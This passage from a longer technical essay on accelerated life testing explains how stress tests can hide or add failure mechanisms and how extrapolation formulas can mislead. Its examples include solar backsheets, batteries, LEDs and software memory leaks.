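| Acceleration factor, 125 °C against 55 °C | 501 | 6.5 |
| Time to failure at 55 °C | 57 years | 15 years |

In the oven, A destroys the devices at around 1,000 hours, long before B could. The engineer examines them, identifies A, looks up the correct activation energy and predicts a life of 57 years. This analysis is correct for A, but B ends the device's life after about 15 years, and no device in the test failed from B.

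Testing more devices would hardly help. Suppose the times in the table are medians, the two mechanisms act independently, and lifetimes under each are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in their natural logarithms. Then B would cause about one in 90,000 failures in the oven but about 97 percent of failures in use.

The error has a predictable direction. Heat speeds up mechanisms with high activation energies most, so they cause a larger share of the failures in a hot oven than at ordinary temperatures. The test is most likely to hide mechanisms that respond weakly to heat, which are relatively fast at ordinary temperatures.

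For data with several kinds of failure, NIST advises modeling each kind separately and treating a unit that failed in another way as a survivor up to that moment, provided that the failures are independent. This would at least prevent a false claim about B. A device that A destroyed at 1,000 hours had survived B for 1,000 hours, which at B's acceleration factor of 6.5 is equivalent to about nine months in use. The test therefore supports a 57-year estimate for A but little more than nine months of freedom from B. The analyst can make this calculation only for a mechanism that someone has thought of, and needs an activation energy from a source other than this test.

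NAVSEA notes that the criteria for accepting a part become more complicated when it has several failure mechanisms with different acceleration factors. A complete system contains many parts, each with its own mechanisms, and Meeker lists system-level accelerated life testing among the method's pitfalls. Escobar and Meeker make engineers and scientists responsible for predicting every mechanism that could limit a new product's life. Whether the list is complete depends on their predictions, because a test doesn't reveal the mechanisms it fails to trigger.

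### Heat that starts a different process

A test can also go wrong by adding a process that does not occur in use. A hen's egg hatches after about 21 days at about 37.5 °C, but in boiling water it is hard-boiled after about ten minutes and will never hatch. The Arrhenius formula still gives an acceleration factor for the two temperatures, which is about 58 with the activation energy of 0.65 eV that Maghsoodloo estimated for motor insulation. A tester who counted the cooked egg as hatched would multiply ten minutes by 58 and wrongly predict that an egg under a hen hatches within ten hours.

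Too much heat boils an egg instead of hatching it sooner, and anyone can see the difference between a boiled egg and a chick. The difference is harder to see in an electronic component, because the failure process at high stress and the one in normal use may both end in the same open circuit. Escobar and Meeker warn that high stress can cause failures that would never occur at use levels, and that engineers who do not recognise them can reach seriously incorrect conclusions.

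In a test at a single temperature, such failures at least err on the safe side, because they make a product look worse than it is, as with the egg. In a test at several temperatures, they can make it look better than it is. Mechanism A from the invented example takes about 4,670, 2,120 and 1,000 hours to cause failure at 105, 115 and 125 °C. If something melts at 125 °C and halves the life there to 500 hours, a line through the three points becomes steeper, and the estimated activation energy rises from 1.0 to about 1.45 eV. Extended down to 55 °C, the steeper line predicts a life of more than 500 years, about nine times the 57 years predicted without the melting.

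### The formula and the sample

Even when a test produces the right failures and misses none, the engineer must still choose a formula for extrapolating. Maghsoodloo analyses a test of 40 integrated circuits, 20 at twice the ordinary electric field and 20 at five times. The Weibull shape parameters were close, at 1.84 and 1.98, so it looks plausible that the stronger field only rescaled the lifetimes. The average lives were 8,298 and 3,464 hours.

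The power law for voltage is one candidate, since voltage is proportional to the field if the material's thickness is fixed. NIST also lists an exponential law, in which life falls by the same factor whenever the voltage rises by a fixed number of volts. Each law has two constants, so each passes exactly through the two averages, and the circuit data give no reason to prefer either. At the ordinary field, the power law gives an average life of about 16,100 hours and the exponential law about 11,100.

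The two laws' predictions differ more when the extrapolation is longer. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of springs in which the raised stress was the distance of compression, and no spring ran for more than 5 million cycles. At the compression of interest, the power law predicted that 10 percent of springs would fail by 900 million cycles, while the exponential law predicted 84 million. The data favoured the power law but could not rule out the exponential one. The engineers judged the power law to be close to the truth, based on their experience with the same failure mode in similar materials.

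The manufacturer can also test the wrong units. Sandia National Laboratories' *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015) describes extreme cases in which engineers subject a minimal number of units, often from a pre-production lot, to one very high stress. If few or none fail, some might claim that the test has demonstrated a level of reliability. But pilot-line units may have been assembled more carefully than later ones, or made from different materials. A small sample can also miss a flaw that only some units have. If 2 percent of shipped units have a flaw that halves their life, a random sample of 50 has a 36 percent chance of containing none of them. The change in epoxy that made Peck's 1986 constants out of date also made later units different from the tested ones, but across a whole industry's chips.

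Customers' operating environments also vary. For a mechanism with an activation energy of 1.0 eV, a device in a cabinet at 65 °C lasts about 35 percent as long as one at 55 °C. So even if all five conditions hold, lifetimes will vary more in the field than in a well-controlled oven. Meeker and Escobar describe methods for predicting field life when use rates and environments vary. These methods require data on how customers use the product.

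### How engineers check that the mechanism is the same

The most direct check is to examine the failed units. A corroded pad looks different from a cracked solder joint under a microscope, even if both gave the same meter reading. Engineers can then sort the failures by mechanism and compare them with units that customers have returned, if the product or a similar one is already in service. This is a good check of relevance but a poor check of completeness, because a hidden mechanism leaves no failed units to examine.

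Analysts can also check the failure times on a probability plot, which shows the fraction of units that have failed against time, with the axes scaled so that a Weibull distribution appears as a straight line. The slope of the line is the shape parameter. If higher stress only rescales time, it shifts the line towards shorter times without changing the slope, so NIST expects the lines from different stress levels to be roughly parallel. Unequal slopes are a warning that the mechanism may have changed. The suspicion about Maghsoodloo's motor insulation came from a similar warning, the wide spread of lifetimes at 260 °C.

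Analysts can also test formally whether the shape parameters are equal. They fit the data twice, once with a separate shape parameter for each stress level and once with a common one, and calculate how much worse the common one fits. ReliaSoft works through an example with 17 units at 133, 143 and 153 °C. The test statistic is 0.481, far below the 4.61 needed for a significant difference at the 10 percent level.

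That result is weaker than it sounds because each temperature had only five or six failures. By the usual large-sample approximation, the test then has roughly an even chance of detecting a shape parameter twice as large at one temperature as at the other two. It would usually miss smaller differences, which could still matter a good deal for the early failures that a warranty covers.

Escobar and Meeker do not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof of equality. In fatigue tests on a superalloy, a metal made for high temperatures, lifetimes appeared to spread out more at low stress than at high stress, but the statistical evidence was not strong. They still preferred a model that allowed the spread to change, because such a change is typical of fatigue and because assuming a constant spread could overestimate life at low stress. The superalloy also shows that lines can fail to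 be parallel without any change of mechanism. Lines can also be parallel when the mechanisms differ, as they would be for mechanisms A and B in the invented example, which have the same spread.

All of these checks require failures, and failures are scarcest near use conditions. None of the 30 Device-A units at 10 °C failed, so there was no line for that temperature to compare with the others. In the invented example, an engineer who tested at 105, 115 and 125 °C would find that A caused almost all the failures. The lines on the probability plot would be parallel, and the median lives would fit an Arrhenius line with the correct activation energy for A. B becomes the faster mechanism only below about 74 °C, where a typical device takes about eight years to fail. An engineer who suspected B could instead look for a stress that speeds it up more than heat does, such as humidity or voltage,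 but would need to know something about B to choose one.

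## Products whose tests and service lives disagreed

As in the invented examples, some tests of real products have produced failures that ordinary use would not cause, and others have missed failures that customers then discovered.

### Failures that appeared only at the highest stress

The study that counted light-emitting diodes as failed at 60 percent of their initial light tested them at six temperatures and two levels of current. No diode dimmed that far during the test, so the analysts fitted a line to each diode's light output over time and calculated when it would cross the threshold. They then used an Arrhenius term for temperature and a power law for current to extrapolate from these calculated lifetimes and predict life in use at 20 °C and 20 milliamps.

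According to Escobar and Meeker, engineers at first included the diodes tested at the harshest combination, 130 °C and 40 milliamps, and got physically impossible estimates of life in use. A new failure mode had appeared in that group, which violated the relevance condition, and the engineers left the group out. The new estimate was no longer impossible, but Escobar and Meeker give no lifetimes from diodes in service that could confirm it.

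The analysis whose interaction term predicted shorter lives at lower stress used related data. Its error came from the formula, whose curved surface turned the wrong way outside the tested range.

A test of insulation for high-performance electromagnets had a problem similar to that of the diodes. The electromagnets would run at 50 kilovolts per millimetre, and the test used five levels from 100 to 361. On a plot of log life against log voltage, the four lower levels lay roughly on a straight line, but the highest did not. Insulation engineers told Escobar and Meeker that heat had probably built up in the material at the highest level, an effect that was not important at the lower ones. If that heat shortened the lives at 361, using them to predict life at 50 would have overstated it, as the melting did in the invented example.

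The engineers could recognise the bad group because they could compare it with four groups tested at lower stress. With only two stress levels, a straight line passes through both averages no matter what happened at the higher level.

### Batteries and the ten-degree rule

A common rule of thumb is that a battery ages twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature. Under the Arrhenius formula, this is exact only for particular pairs of temperature and activation energy. Between 25 and 35 °C, for example, the rate doubles if the activation energy is 0.55 eV. It rises by a factor of 1.5 at 0.3 eV and by a factor of 3.5 at 1.0 eV.

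One device company stored zinc button cells at 23 °C and 60 °C to find out how long they would keep. The ten-degree rule gives an acceleration factor of 13 between those temperatures. The company calculated a factor of 21, because the cells lost 7 percent of their capacity in 40 days at 60 °C and 6 percent in two years at 23 °C. The same calculation for later periods of the two tests gives less than 16. Depending on the factor, 100 days at 60 °C could represent 3.6, 5.8 or 4.3 years at 23 °C.

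If heat only sped up the aging, the acceleration factor would stay constant, so its drop from 21 to 16 is a warning that heat may also have changed how the product aged. Some of the drop may come from the company's calculation, which assumed that capacity fell in a straight line, although both curves were flattening. The company also could not check the Arrhenius formula, because it tested at only two temperatures.

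Lithium-ion cells showed a clearer break in a test where engineers repeatedly charged and discharged eight cells at each of 10, 25, 45 and 60 °C. At the three lower temperatures, capacity loss slowed and then settled at a fairly steady rate. The cells at 60 °C behaved the same way for 250 cycles, then lost capacity much faster and began to differ widely from one another. A different mechanism may have taken over, although capacity readings alone can't identify it. An Arrhenius line through the losses at 250 cycles still accounted for 95 percent of the variation, and an analyst who missed the bend in the points might have accepted that fit.

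Heat also doesn't speed up every process that ages these cells. Above about 25 °C, the main process is the growth of a film on the negative electrode. At lower temperatures, metallic lithium tends to build up on the electrode instead, and cold makes this worse. A company that tested only in hot chambers and extrapolated with the ten-degree rule would predict the longest life in the cold, but this breaks the completeness condition because cold cells may age by a mechanism the test never triggered.

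### Solar modules that cracked outdoors

A solar module has a plastic backsheet that insulates its live parts from the outside. In the 2010s some manufacturers adopted a cheaper polyamide sheet known as AAA. Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing through failure analysis of polyamide-based photovoltaic backsheets* that these sheets began to crack through after as little as four years outdoors, and that more than 90 percent had failed within seven. Such cracks can cause electric shocks and arcing. The industry installed more than 12 gigawatts of modules with the sheet, and the sheet's manufacturer went bankrupt.

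Solar module backsheets are meant to last for the module's warranty, usually 25 to 30 years. Before sale, modules go through qualification tests under IEC 61215. Passing does not predict how long a module will last, but buyers can reasonably take it as evidence against early, widespread failure. The standard tests did not reproduce the backsheet cracking seen in service.

To find out why, Owen-Bellini and colleagues put small four-cell modules through a newer test, combined-accelerated stress testing. Their chamber applied ultraviolet light, humidity, water spray, voltage, mechanical load and temperatures from −20 to 90 °C, all within limits that occur in nature. A module that spent 184 days in the chamber cracked severely. They also exposed one sheet to ultraviolet light alone, at more than four times the module's dose, and kept another at 90 °C in the dark for longer than the module had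 spent at that temperature. Neither sheet showed much chemical change.

The researchers concluded that the cracking takes several steps. Light and heat together oxidise the surface, which develops tiny cracks. The polypropylene in the core becomes more crystalline and probably more brittle. When the module cools, the plastic contracts and the small cracks spread through the whole sheet. A test that applies these stresses separately may never produce the full sequence.

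In *Material characterization of seven photovoltaic backsheets using seven accelerated test conditions*, Uličná, Arnold and colleagues found that AAA lost nearly all its toughness, the energy it can absorb before breaking, within 1,000 hours in all seven tests. Three of those tests used only heat and humidity. Ordinary chamber conditions could therefore weaken the sheet badly, but a brittle sheet may stay in one piece until something pulls on it. The IEC added a tensile test, which stretches strips of the sheet until they break, only after AAA had failed in the field.

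Even after a module has cracked, a test can miss the damage if it measures the wrong thing. Kiwa PVEL's *Backsheet Durability Sequence*, a procedure from a commercial test laboratory, omits the usual wet-leakage test because visibly cracked modules from the field have passed it. The laboratory inspects the sheet under magnification instead. So the qualification tests probably missed AAA's weakness both because they did not combine the stresses that cause cracks and because they did not measure the loss of toughness that precedes cracking.

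### Damp heat that destroys a good material

The standard qualification tests include 1,000 hours of damp heat at 85 °C and 85 percent humidity, the same conditions chip makers used. Many backsheets have a core of PET, the polyester in drinks bottles, and hot water vapour breaks its long molecules apart by hydrolysis. In tests by Uličná and colleagues, three PET sheets began to weaken at around 1,000 hours and had lost all their strength by 3,000. The PET in the aged modules crumbled when the researchers tried to cut out samples.

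At the same humidity, the sheets lost less than 25 percent of their strength at 65 °C and less than 5 percent at 45 °C. PET changes from glassy to rubbery at about 80 °C, so the sheets in the hottest chamber were in a different physical state from those in the other two. Peck had found the same kind of limit in the epoxy around chips.

Hacke, Owen-Bellini and colleagues (2023), in *Acceleration Factors for Combined-Accelerated Stress Testing of Photovoltaic Modules*, calculate that the 85 °C chamber hydrolyses PET about 5,000 times as fast as Miami's climate does, so two days in the chamber do as much of this damage as 25 years outdoors. At that rate, the 1,000 hours after which the sheets began to weaken equal about 570 years in Miami. The factor is uncertain, partly because the extrapolation crosses the temperature at which PET changes state. But even if it were ten times too high, this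 reaction would take about 57 years to begin weakening the sheets.

Sheets with a PET core between two layers of a fluorine-based plastic have been used outdoors since the 1980s with few reported problems. DuPont (2013), which sells the outer film for these sheets and so has a commercial interest in the finding, reported that PET cores lost mechanical strength in long damp-heat tests but not in humid places outdoors.

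Hydrolysis does occur in service, but slowly. The test chamber sped it up so much that it destroyed sheets that would in practice fail from something else, if they failed at all. After 4,000 hours of damp heat, AAA still had more than half its tensile strength, while the PET sheets had none. A buyer who relied on this result could have chosen AAA, which cracks outdoors within seven years, over the sheet with a 30-year record.

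The same chamber may be too mild for other kinds of damage. Kiwa PVEL describes a group of modules in Taiwan, all of which had corroded cell surfaces because moisture had come through the backsheet. The laboratory has seen similar corrosion in its own damp-heat tests, but says that 1,000 hours may not be long enough to reveal it. It also has an interest, because it sells a longer test, but its claim is consistent with the case of PET, since the same test duration may represent centuries of one process and only a few years of another.

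The form of the sample can also add failures. Uličná and colleagues tested some backsheets as loose pieces and others in small modules. Under ultraviolet light, the inner layer of one type of backsheet cracked in every loose piece but in none of the modules, where the other parts shielded it. The loose pieces therefore did not represent the product as customers would use it.

### One chamber with four acceleration factors

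Combined testing avoids the most extreme distortions, but no single factor converts hours of testing into years of service. Hacke and colleagues calculated separate factors for the hot, humid part of their procedure, each relative to conditions in Florida. The last column of the table applies these factors to the 184 days after which the AAA module had cracked severely.

| Process | Acceleration factor | Florida equivalent of 184 days |
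|---|---|---|
| Corrosion of the cells | 14.1 | 7 years |
| Ultraviolet damage to the outer layer | 17.3 | 9 years |
| Fatigue of solder joints | 23.5 | 12 years |
| Hydrolysis of PET | 426 | 215 years |

A module that came out of this chamber with a broken PET core could still be a good product, but broken solder joints would give its owner more reason to worry. An engineer has to open the module to find out which part failed.

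### Field returns as a check

In the diode, insulation and lithium-ion tests, the data contained a warning: an impossible estimate, a group that did not fit the line, or a sudden drop in capacity. The usual advice is to rely on examining failed units, but here the data could reveal a new process, though not identify it. When a test misses a mechanism, its data contain no such warning; engineers learned about the cracking of AAA from modules that had been outdoors for years.

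Returned modules also let researchers check whether a new test causes damage in the same way as field use does. Owen-Bellini and colleagues compared the module that cracked in their test chamber with modules from Changshu, Rome, Bergamo and Tonopah. Infrared measurements showed similar oxidation products on the outer surfaces of the field and chamber samples. But the large cracks in the chamber module ran over the metal ribbons that connect the cells, while those in the modules from Rome and Bergamo ran between the cells.

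The cracks between the cells had apparently started on the inner side of the sheet. The researchers suspected acetic acid, which can form in the plastic around the cells and attack polyamide. If so, the modules and the chamber sample shared a failure mode, a cracked backsheet, but part of the mechanism differed. The chamber sample's cracks over the ribbons are probably realistic too, because other researchers had found cracks there outdoors. Owen-Bellini and colleagues recommended the same analysis on a field module with cracks over the ribbons, which none of their four had.

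Field failures can also test an acceleration factor. Cracks in AAA became visible after about 120 days in the chamber. If they take six years to appear outdoors, the actual factor is about 18, close to the 17.3 that Hacke and colleagues calculated for ultraviolet damage. The match is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because no one knows exactly when cracks first appear in the field. The field reports also came from Nevada, Arizona and south-west France, while the calculation was for Florida. The activation energy used in the calculation, 38.5 kilojoules per mole, has an uncertainty of more than half its value.

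The greatest weakness of field returns is that they arrive late. Hacke and colleagues observe that the industry typically writes a standard test only after a failure has caused extensive trouble. NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, helped to develop a test that reproduces the backsheet cracks and is now part of an IEC specification. The delay was much longer for potential-induced degradation, in which high voltage gradually reduces a module's output. Researchers reported the problem in 1977 and proposed test methods a year later, but few companies used them. It took field failures that became expensive between 2005 and 2015 to make the industry test for it, and the qualification standard did not include a test until 2021.

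Even the combined test initially missed a known field failure. Another type of backsheet, with an outer layer of the fluorine-based plastic PVDF, had cracked outdoors after five or six years. It did not crack in the hot, humid sequence because the moisture kept the plastic soft. When researchers added dry and cold sequences, it developed cracks like those in the field. They had reason to doubt the first result because modules had already cracked outdoors, but they would have had no such reason with a new material.

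## Whether the mechanism must be known or experience is enough

Engineers often extrapolate from accelerated tests with formulas that no full theory supports. The Arrhenius, Coffin-Manson and Peck formulas all began as descriptions of observations. Their use seems to count against the claim that an accelerated test requires a known failure mechanism. If these formulas work, an engineer could reasonably ask whether a formula that fits is enough.

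Whether the mechanism must be known depends on why the engineer trusts the formula. The formula may follow from a physical theory of the failure process, or it may have held many times before for the same kind of damage. It may also only fit the data from the present test, and Escobar and Meeker warn that such a formula can fit those data very well and still give nonsense outside their range.

### Theory of the slowest step

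A theory can justify extrapolation without describing the whole failure process. When one slow step determines how fast the process runs, Escobar and Meeker think that understanding this rate-limiting step well may be enough.

The engineer also needs to know that the slowest step in the test is also the slowest in ordinary use. Suppose a part fails after two steps, one following the other, and each takes 500 hours at 125 °C. The first has an activation energy of 0.3 eV and the second 1.0 eV. At 55 °C the first step takes about 3,200 hours and the second about 250,000 hours, so the part lasts 29 years. An engineer who measured lives only at temperatures close to 125 °C would find a single activation energy of about 0.65 eV and predict 6.5 years. This error is at least on the safe side, because the part has to go through both steps before it fails. When either of two mechanisms can destroy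 the part on its own, as in the earlier example, the same ignorance makes the predicted life too long.

Theory can also produce a rival to an established empirical formula. Escobar and Meeker mention Klinger's proposal to replace relative humidity in Peck's formula with *RH*/(1 − *RH*), which comes from a model of how corrosion proceeds. Suppose an engineer keeps Peck's 1986 exponent and chooses Klinger's so that both formulas give the same change in life between 85 and 60 percent humidity. Peck's formula then predicts that a chip lasts 47 times as long at 20 percent as at 85 percent, and Klinger's predicts about 9 times. As with the rival empirical formulas, the choice of formula matters most in dry climates.

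Meeker and Escobar (1998) say in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that extrapolation raises serious concerns even when analysts use an appropriate physical model.

### A good fit to the wrong curve

Escobar and Meeker's example of a formula that fits well and extrapolates badly comes from the fatigue tests on a superalloy. The analysts let the logarithm of life depend on the stress *x* through a parabola:

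typical log life = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x* + *β*₂*x*²

The squared term lets the curve bend with the data, but it also forces the curve to turn around at *x* = −*β*₁/(2*β*₂). On one side of that point, the formula predicts that the metal will last longer as stress increases. If the turning point lies outside the tested range, the fitted curve looks sensible wherever there are data.

Maghsoodloo's motor insulation test, which gives four average lives at temperatures between 190 and 260 °C, shows how large the effect can be. The table compares an Arrhenius line through the logarithms of those averages with a parabola on the same axes.

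| | Arrhenius line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error at the test temperatures | 13 percent | under 0.5 percent |
| Predicted life at 180 °C | 11,350 hours | 15,050 hours |
| Predicted life at 100 °C | 42 years | 7,400 years |
| Above 308 °C | life keeps falling | life rises with temperature |

The parabola fits the data far more closely, which is the usual standard, but this is weak evidence for it because it has three constants to match four averages. At 180 °C, just below the tested range, the two curves differ by about a third. Further from that range, the parabola gives a life of thousands of years, and it implies that extreme heat would benefit the insulation.

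Escobar and Meeker advise using simple models "with the right shape", which they say have generally been more useful than elaborate ones with many constants. To do this, an engineer has to know the right shape from a source other than these four averages.

### What a long record can justify

For motor insulation, that knowledge comes from experience. Nelson advises suspecting the data before suspecting the Arrhenius relationship, and in this test the four points do bend away from the line. An engineer who took his advice would keep the line and look for something wrong with the points. The widely scattered group at 260 °C is an obvious place to look. It seems right to give a long record with the same kind of material more weight than one test of 40 units.

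The record also has to apply to the present product. Escobar and Meeker write of extensive experience with "particular combinations of variables and failure mechanisms", so an engineer who has not identified the mechanism can't tell which experience applies. If the insulation at 260 °C failed by a different process, decades of results on ordinary heat ageing would be of little use for that group. Peck's constants became outdated when manufacturers changed their epoxy, even though the mechanism was the same.

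A record of past successes also gives less assurance than people may expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should give it a probability of

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

of succeeding next time. Ten successes out of ten give 92 percent, and it takes 98 to reach 99 percent. The calculation assumes that the new case is of the same kind as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software products, and doubted, for example, whether experience with a system that lands an aircraft automatically would carry over to one that controls it throughout the flight. Engineers who work with materials are better placed, because they can examine a failed part and see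 whether it failed in the familiar way.

Escobar and Meeker note that engineers often rely on empirical relationships but rarely have data to check them over the whole range of interest. If every earlier test also ran hot, even a hundred that agree may not confirm how the product behaves at ordinary temperature. Products returned from service, or samples left for years at ordinary temperature, are much better evidence.

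### Evans on necessity and distance

In 1977 the reliability engineer Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker quote on large acceleration factors, argued that an urgent need for results does not justify an accelerated test, even when it is "the only game in town". Engineers sometimes defend a doubtful extrapolation on those grounds, but Evans asked for physical models or empirical evidence. He therefore accepted experience as a justification.

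When he later remarked that factors much above 10 tend to be imaginary, he described the calculations behind them as "lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". Errors grow with the distance of the extrapolation because the unknown constant in both the Arrhenius formula and the power laws is in an exponent. Raising it by 10 percent changes an acceleration factor *AF* to *AF*^1.1. A factor of 10 becomes 12.6, which many engineers could accept, but a factor of 1,000 becomes about 2,000, and one of 100,000 becomes more than 300,000. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos also list extreme extrapolation among the pitfalls of accelerated testing.

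Evans's limit of 10 is best read as a rule of thumb. Peck's factor of about 100 for the standard humidity test was based on many published results, but the later constants nearly doubled it, which is about what one would expect from Evans's warning. Evans recommended sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with other plausible values to see how much the answer changes.

A failure mechanism can therefore be "known" without a complete theory. Someone must have identified the process that ends the product's life and checked how the speed of that process responds to the stress, over a range that reaches use conditions or comes reasonably close to them. Motor insulation meets this standard without a theory of every reaction inside it. Fitting a formula to the present test is not enough, because the test has no data at the use conditions where the formula is needed.

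### A web server that ran out of memory

This definition is hard to apply to software. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that hardware breaks or wears out, while a program's faults are there from the first day and stay there. A program may therefore have no failure mechanism to speed up.

Some programs nevertheless become slower and more likely to fail the longer they run, which researchers call software ageing. According to *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT) Applied to Software Systems* (Trivedi, 2021), the program's internal state deteriorates as the effects of small errors accumulate. For example, a program may leak memory or fail to release locks on files and data. Restarting the program usually restores it, although the bug remains. Companies that run such programs want to know how long they last so that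 they can schedule restarts before a crash.

Matias, Trivedi and Maciel (2010), in *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure*, applied hardware testing methods to software ageing. They tested version 2.0.48 of the Apache web server, which leaks memory when visitors request dynamic pages (pages the server assembles on demand). Earlier experiments had shown that larger pages made the ageing worse, so the researchers used page size as the stress.

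In the test Trivedi describes, ordinary use meant pages of 200 kilobytes, and the researchers tested three larger sizes, with seven runs at each. They watched a single server process and counted it as failed when it grew past 100 megabytes. They chose this limit because a machine with 3 gigabytes of memory would run out if about 30 of its 200 processes grew that large. They measured the process's life in requests instead of hours.

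A process lasted on average about 9,100 requests at the smallest of the three page sizes tested, 3,700 at the next and 2,200 at the largest. The lifetimes at each size followed a Weibull distribution, with shape parameters of 24, 25 and 22. These are similar, as they should be if larger pages only rescale time. They are also very high, so processes under the same stress failed at nearly the same age. That is plausible for a leak that takes a little more memory with almost every request.

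The researchers fitted an inverse power law and found an exponent of 2.03, so doubling the page size cuts the life to about a quarter. They estimated the exponent from the failures rather than deriving it from the server's code, and used it to predict a mean life of 36,548 requests at 200 kilobytes. When they ran the server at that size, they observed a mean of 34,357. The prediction was about 6 percent too high, and the observed mean fell within the 90 percent confidence interval.

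This is a better check than most hardware tests get, and it was practical because the extrapolation was short, with acceleration factors of about 4, 9 and 15. The 21 accelerated runs took 105,600 requests, about a seventh of the 721,497 for the same number of runs at the ordinary page size.

The result meets the standard set out above because the researchers had identified the process and checked its response to page size down to use conditions. But the prediction covers only the leak, and only in a server whose visitors request pages of one size.

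### The same mechanism over a longer distance

Other experiments on software ageing saved far more time, but their results are harder to trust. Matias, Barbetta and colleagues (2010), in *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments*, estimated a web server's life from measurements of its degradation under stress and cut the experiment time by a factor of about 685. Larger time savings make the estimate harder to check, because checking it requires the long test that the researchers wanted to avoid.

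Zhao, Jin and colleagues, in *Injecting Memory Leaks to Accelerate Software Failures*, tested a simulated online bookshop limited to 128 megabytes of memory. They altered its search page to leak about a megabyte at a time, and varied how often it leaked to create four stress levels, with average leak rates of 56, 69, 98 and 166 kilobytes per second. All 28 runs ended when the program ran out of memory, which took from 425 to 1,360 seconds.

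In a run of four and a half days without the added leaks, memory use grew by 0.0121 kilobytes per second, so the lowest stress was about 4,600 times the ordinary level. A power law with an exponent of 0.90, combined with a lognormal distribution, gave a mean life of 24.4 days (90 percent confidence interval, 15.6 to 38.2 days). A Weibull distribution fitted almost as well. Zhao and colleagues report a mean of about 10 days for it, but the constants they print give about 17 days.

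The mechanism gives a reason to doubt all of these figures. If a program fails when leaks have filled a fixed amount of memory, a program that leaks half as fast should last twice as long, and the exponent should be 1. The leak rates and failure times agree with this at the three lower levels, where the program lost between 65,900 and 67,000 kilobytes before it failed. At the highest level it lost about 73,900 kilobytes. Something seems to have been different about the fastest leak, and that group lowered the exponent. A fit to the other three groups gives an exponent of almost exactly 1 and a mean life of about 61 days.

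So a difference of about a tenth in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of 2.5. The confidence interval did not account for this, because it was calculated by assuming that one power law holds from 166 kilobytes per second down to 0.0121. Zhao and colleagues took a plot of the residuals (the differences between the data and the model) as confirmation of a good fit, but all the points in it came from the stressed runs.

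The 61-day figure is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues added the leak themselves, and the slow memory growth in the unaltered bookshop program may have another cause. That growth totalled less than 5 megabytes and might have levelled off before it filled the memory. Nobody ran the unaltered program until it failed. So they understood the leak they had added very well, but had not shown that the same process would make the program fail in ordinary use.

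### Faults that wait for the right input

Most software faults don't accumulate in this way. Suppose that a program gives a wrong answer for one input in ten million and handles every other input correctly. It is no closer to failure after a month than on the first day. Butler and Finelli treat such a program as having a constant probability *p* of failure for each input. If inputs arrive at a rate *K*, the probability that it fails within a time *t* is approximately

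1 − exp(−*Kpt*)

The program fails at some rate even though nothing in it is wearing out. At 10 inputs per second, it fails about once every 12 days. A tester who fed it the same mixture of inputs 100 times as fast would expect a failure in under three hours, and could multiply the time to failure by 100 to estimate what it would be at the original speed. This is the same method as the washing machine test, and it is valid as long as the faster pace doesn't change how the program behaves.

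The tester has no similar way to make the inputs harsher. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software fails because of particular combinations of events, "rather than from excessive levels of some identifiable stress factor". Unusual inputs might trigger the fault in minutes or never trigger it, and no formula converts either result into a failure rate for ordinary inputs. A heavy load on an operating system does act somewhat like a stress, but they say nobody clearly understands its effect on the computer. They regard stress testing of software as an aid to finding bugs, not a way to measure dependability.

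That leaves testing under realistic conditions, which takes far too long for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli consider a flight control program whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours. The first failure would take more than a million years on average to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

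Running the tests faster helps only in special cases. In Butler and Finelli's formula, the expected time to the first failure is

test time = *R* × *K* × *t* ÷ *P*

where *R* is the time it takes to test one input and *P* is the allowed probability of failure in a mission of length *t*. If the program receives one input a day and the tester can check one in a tenth of a second, the first failure takes about 16 months. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second, so there is little idle time to remove. Slower systems tend to do more computing for each input, and the tester must also work out whether each answer was correct.

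Engineers have tried to extrapolate from the bugs they find and remove. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the logarithms of the probabilities lay roughly on a straight line. If that line continued, the program would meet the flight control requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years. Six repaired bugs are poor evidence about the twenty-third, and Butler and Finelli see little reason to think that a model that works at moderate reliability also works at extreme reliability.

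Another idea is to have separate teams each write a version of the program, then use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, two would very rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than would be expected if failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

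A long run without failures is only limited evidence of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone with no prior opinion, who has seen a program run for a time *t* without failing, should give it even odds of running for another *t*. After a thousand hours without failure, the median time to the next failure would therefore be another thousand hours. An engineer who claimed a median of a million hours after such a test would need to have believed roughly that figure beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. They also mention a draft British guideline for nuclear plants, under which engineers could not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it appeared to be, so the plant's designers would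 have to add other safeguards.

An accelerated life test requires an identified process whose rate changes with the stress in a way that someone has checked. The Apache server's memory leak shows that this process need not be physical. The same server could also contain a fault that one rare request would trigger. Larger pages would fill the server's memory sooner, but the 21 runs give no estimate of when a visitor will send that request.

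## Tests that find weaknesses and tests that predict life

A test can be useful even if it doesn't estimate when a product will fail. Littlewood and Strigini value stress testing software for the bugs it exposes, and hardware engineers also run some accelerated tests only to find weaknesses. Escobar and Meeker point out that engineers use the term "accelerated test" for two kinds of test with completely different purposes.

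Engineers use quantitative accelerated tests to estimate life under use conditions, as in the tests of Device-A and the motor insulation. They generally know beforehand which failure modes interest them. In a qualitative accelerated test, engineers look for design or manufacturing flaws to remove. The best-known example is the highly accelerated life test (HALT), in which they raise the stress until the product breaks. O'Reilly's handbook chapter *HALT and FMVT* points out that the name is misleading because the test doesn't measure life.

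### How engineers run a HALT

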